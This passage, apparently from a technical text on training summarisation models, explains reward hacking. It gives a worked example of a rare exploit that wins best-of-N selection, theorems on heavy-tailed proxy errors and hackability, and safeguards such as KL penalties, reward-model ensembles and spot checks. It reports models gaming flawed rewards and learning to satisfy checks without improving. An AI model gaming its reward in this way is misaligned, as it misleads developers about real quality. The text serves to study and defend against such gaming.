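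An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output, which is harmless because it still ranks the outputs correctly. Whether a proxy's errors do harm depends on whether they favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

### One summary in a thousand

An invented example shows how a small error can decide the outcome. 99.9% of a summariser's summaries are honest, and their reward equals their quality exactly. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 0.1% exploit a flaw in the reward. Each gets a reward of 5, higher than practically any honest summary, but has a quality of −3.

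Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.97 over all summaries. A developer who checks 200 random summaries will miss the exploit 82% of the time ($0.999^{200}$) and find a perfect correlation. The next table shows what happens when a program keeps the summary with the highest reward. The last column is for a reward that has a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, but its errors are normally distributed and it has no exploits.

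| Summaries to choose from | Chance of picking an exploit | Average reward | Average quality | Average quality with the noisier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.74 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.71 | 1.62 |

With four summaries to choose from, the exploit hardly matters, and the more accurate reward is twice as good as the noisy one. But the more accurate reward produces worse summaries than no selection at all when there are 1,000 to choose from, while the noisy one still helps. This happens because the correlation of 0.97 describes typical summaries, and selection from 1,000 depends almost entirely on the unusual ones that score highest.

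Training on the reward can gradually lead to the same result. If one summary in 1,000 is an exploit, 1,000 GRPO groups of eight summaries will contain about eight exploits, each with an advantage of about 2.3. Each exploit makes similar summaries more probable at the next step, so their share rises. Real cases of this kind include the lists of possible answers written by Cmprsr's compressor and the copying that Delta-KL's plain average favoured.

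### Moderate errors and extreme ones

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved formal versions of this contrast. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ the error. If both are light-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and the error is independent of quality, then optimising the reward still improves true quality. If quality also has no upper limit, a weak enough KL penalty gives summaries of arbitrarily high quality.

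If the error is heavy-tailed, a summariser can get a huge average reward with almost no change in quality or KL divergence, so no limit on the divergence, however strict, prevents this. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then average 2,000, so raising their chance from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average reward and about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the chance of an error above 100,000 from one in 10 billion to one in 10,000 also adds about 20 to the average reward, but only about 0.001 nats to the divergence. The rest of the time, the summariser writes as it did before.

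Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward only slightly.

Many rewards for summaries can't have a heavy upper tail because they have a maximum. The share of questions answered correctly, for example, never exceeds 1. A maximum rules out the infinite rewards in the theorem but not the exploit in the table, which only has to score higher than the honest summaries. The independence assumption is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward model overrates long summaries, its errors grow as the summariser learns to write more, and the theorem no longer guarantees that quality will keep improving.

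### What counts as hacking

"Reward hacking" has more than one formal definition, and the choice affects which proxies count as safe.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a strict one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of summariser $\pi$. A proxy is hackable if there are two possible summarisers $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

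Even a proxy that ranks all individual summaries correctly can be hackable. Suppose a source has a bad, a decent and an excellent summary, with true values of 0, 0.9 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One summariser always writes the decent summary, so it averages 0.9 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. Another writes the excellent summary 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time, so it averages 0.6 on both. The second summariser scores higher on the proxy even though its true average is lower.

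Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may assign any probabilities to its outputs, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible models exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same value. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of models, but reward training adjusts probabilities continuously, so it isn't limited to a finite set. They make no assumptions about which models training will reach, and they point out that a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

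Developers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require a correlation of $r > 0$ between the two on the outputs of a starting model. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the starting model's. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which average speed normally goes with short journeys. Cars trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so the traffic already on the motorway moved freely and everyone else waited. Under this definition, the chatbots whose quality levelled off in Wang and colleagues' experiment hadn't hacked their rewards, although half the gain was illusory.

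Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. For summaries it reads

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The $\Delta$ terms are the changes in average reward, the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the starting model, and $\chi^2$ (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the trained summariser has moved from the starting model. The bound assumes that the trained summariser writes nothing the starting model couldn't have written.

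In the one-in-a-thousand example, the bound guarantees an improvement of 0.77 standard deviations for the best of 4 and 0.99 for the best of 100. For the best of 1,000 the bound is negative, so it correctly gives no guarantee of improvement. But these figures use the true correlation of 0.97. The developer whose 200 checks missed the exploit would estimate $r$ as 1, so the penalty would be zero and the formula would give an improvement of about 4.3 when the real change is −0.7. The theorem is still valid, but its main input, the correlation, is hard to measure when errors are rare.

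Medicine faced this problem earlier. A trial that waits for deaths or heart attacks takes years, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that can stand in for the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion. With $T$ for the true outcome, $S$ for the surrogate and $Z$ for the treatment, its central requirement is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

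In words, once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome. Correlation alone doesn't ensure this. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress them. Of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

For a summariser the treatment is the training, so summaries with the same reward should be equally good before and after it. This test is demanding and useful, but passing it isn't sufficient. The one-in-a-thousand example passes perfectly, because summaries with a reward of 5 have a quality of −3 at every stage. Quality still falls because it doesn't keep rising with the reward at the top of the scale, so a developer has to check that too. As with drugs, a proxy that has passed for one training method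 may fail for another.

### Safeguards and their limits

A KL penalty helps only within a range of strengths. For the reward $r$ in the example, the best summariser under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each summary's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$, about 1% of its summaries are exploits and average quality is 0.46. Halving $\beta$ to 1 raises average quality to 0.67, even though 8% of summaries are now exploits. Halving it again to 0.5 raises the share of exploits to 75% and lowers average quality to −1.7. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that the proxy's influence grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

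There is also no standard KL divergence that developers can treat as safe. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N selection and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved much further from the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead, which grows much faster for outputs that the starting model rarely produced. If a summary becomes 100 times as probable, it contributes 4.6 to the average that defines the KL divergence and 99 to the one for chi-squared. In their language-model test, training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.9, but the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs.

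Early stopping keeps the gain and avoids the decline only if someone measures the direct outcome during training, because the proxy keeps rising past the peak. If people prefer the summaries to the references 65% of the time at one checkpoint and 60% at a later one, it takes about 750 comparisons at each checkpoint for the difference to be twice its standard error. At two minutes per comparison, that is 25 hours of work per checkpoint. Noisy ratings also overstate the quality of the checkpoint chosen as the best of many, so the final model needs a test on fresh summaries.

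Using several metrics together protects against errors that they don't share. The agreement filter described earlier relied on this when it discarded pairs on which two metrics disagreed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea partly on summaries, using 25 reward models of each size trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out comparisons differed by about a percentage point or less. Yet two models with different seeds in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns language from general text, disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Reward training then increased the disagreement.

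Combining five reward models worked better than using one, especially if their pretraining differed, but all five could share a bias. Summarisers trained on combined scores for factual consistency still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained on combined scores for overall quality still wrote ones that were too long. Agreement between metrics is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though disagreement is a good warning sign.

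That leaves regular checks on the direct measure. Reading random summaries is a poor way to find rare exploits. In the example, reading 200 of them would miss the exploit 82% of the time. Scoring a summary takes much less effort than reading it, so a developer can instead have the model write 3,000 summaries and read only the 20 with the highest rewards for their sources. This would catch the exploit 95% of the time.

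Wang and colleagues put checks into the training itself. In a random share of cases, the stronger reward models' score replaced the proxy's, with a fine if the proxy had overrated the output by more than a set amount. They kept the average fine the same, so rarer checks carried larger fines. Judge models that had no part in the training then compared the results with the starting model's outputs:

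| Safeguard | Outputs preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Checks on 2% of outputs, large fines | 67.2% |
| Checks on 20% of outputs, small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks where two proxies disagreed most (about 8% of outputs) | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 61.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, partly because a rare large penalty dominates the update it occurs in. Checking where the proxies disagreed produced the highest figure, but gained no more per check than random checking. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered a check, though this excess was statistically uncertain. Two common remedies did worse than using no remedy. These results come from small chatbots, so the ranking could be different for summaries.

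Once checks affect the reward, the summariser learns to satisfy them too, so the developer needs a separate measure that is not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a language model on their "true" reward because it could also be hacked.

New human judgements can also be used to retrain the proxy on the summariser's latest outputs, as Stiennon and colleagues did between rounds. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, although the improvement began to level off after three. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update to a proxy that learned only a numerical score brought it back into line with the expert model it imitated, but the model being trained over-optimised it again within 200 steps.

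### Conditions a developer can test

A proxy can replace the direct measure only for a particular summariser, kind of source and amount of optimisation. The reward in the example is excellent for picking the best of four summaries but useless for picking the best of 1,000. For any one combination of these, a developer can test five conditions, the first two before any training.

1. The proxy ranks summaries of the same source correctly. A correlation across different sources or whole systems doesn't establish this, because a proxy can do well there just by recognising easy sources or strong systems.
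2. Quality keeps rising as selection gets harder. The developer picks the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 summaries by the proxy, and people compare the winners without knowing which is which. A proxy that fails here isn't safe for training that pushes at least as hard. One that passes may still fail, since reward training can reach summaries that would never turn up among 256 samples.
3. Summaries with the same reward are equally good before and after a short training run. If the later ones are worse, the summariser has started to earn reward in some other way than by improving.
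4. A second metric that works differently also improves. For a consistency reward based on entailment, another entailment model is a weak choice, and questions written from the source are a better one because they also detect omissions.
5. The direct measure, kept out of training, still improves at regular checkpoints, with enough readers to detect a decline that would matter. For the hospital memo, that means nurses answering questions about the pump, and the developer should decide in advance how many extra wrong answers would stop the run.
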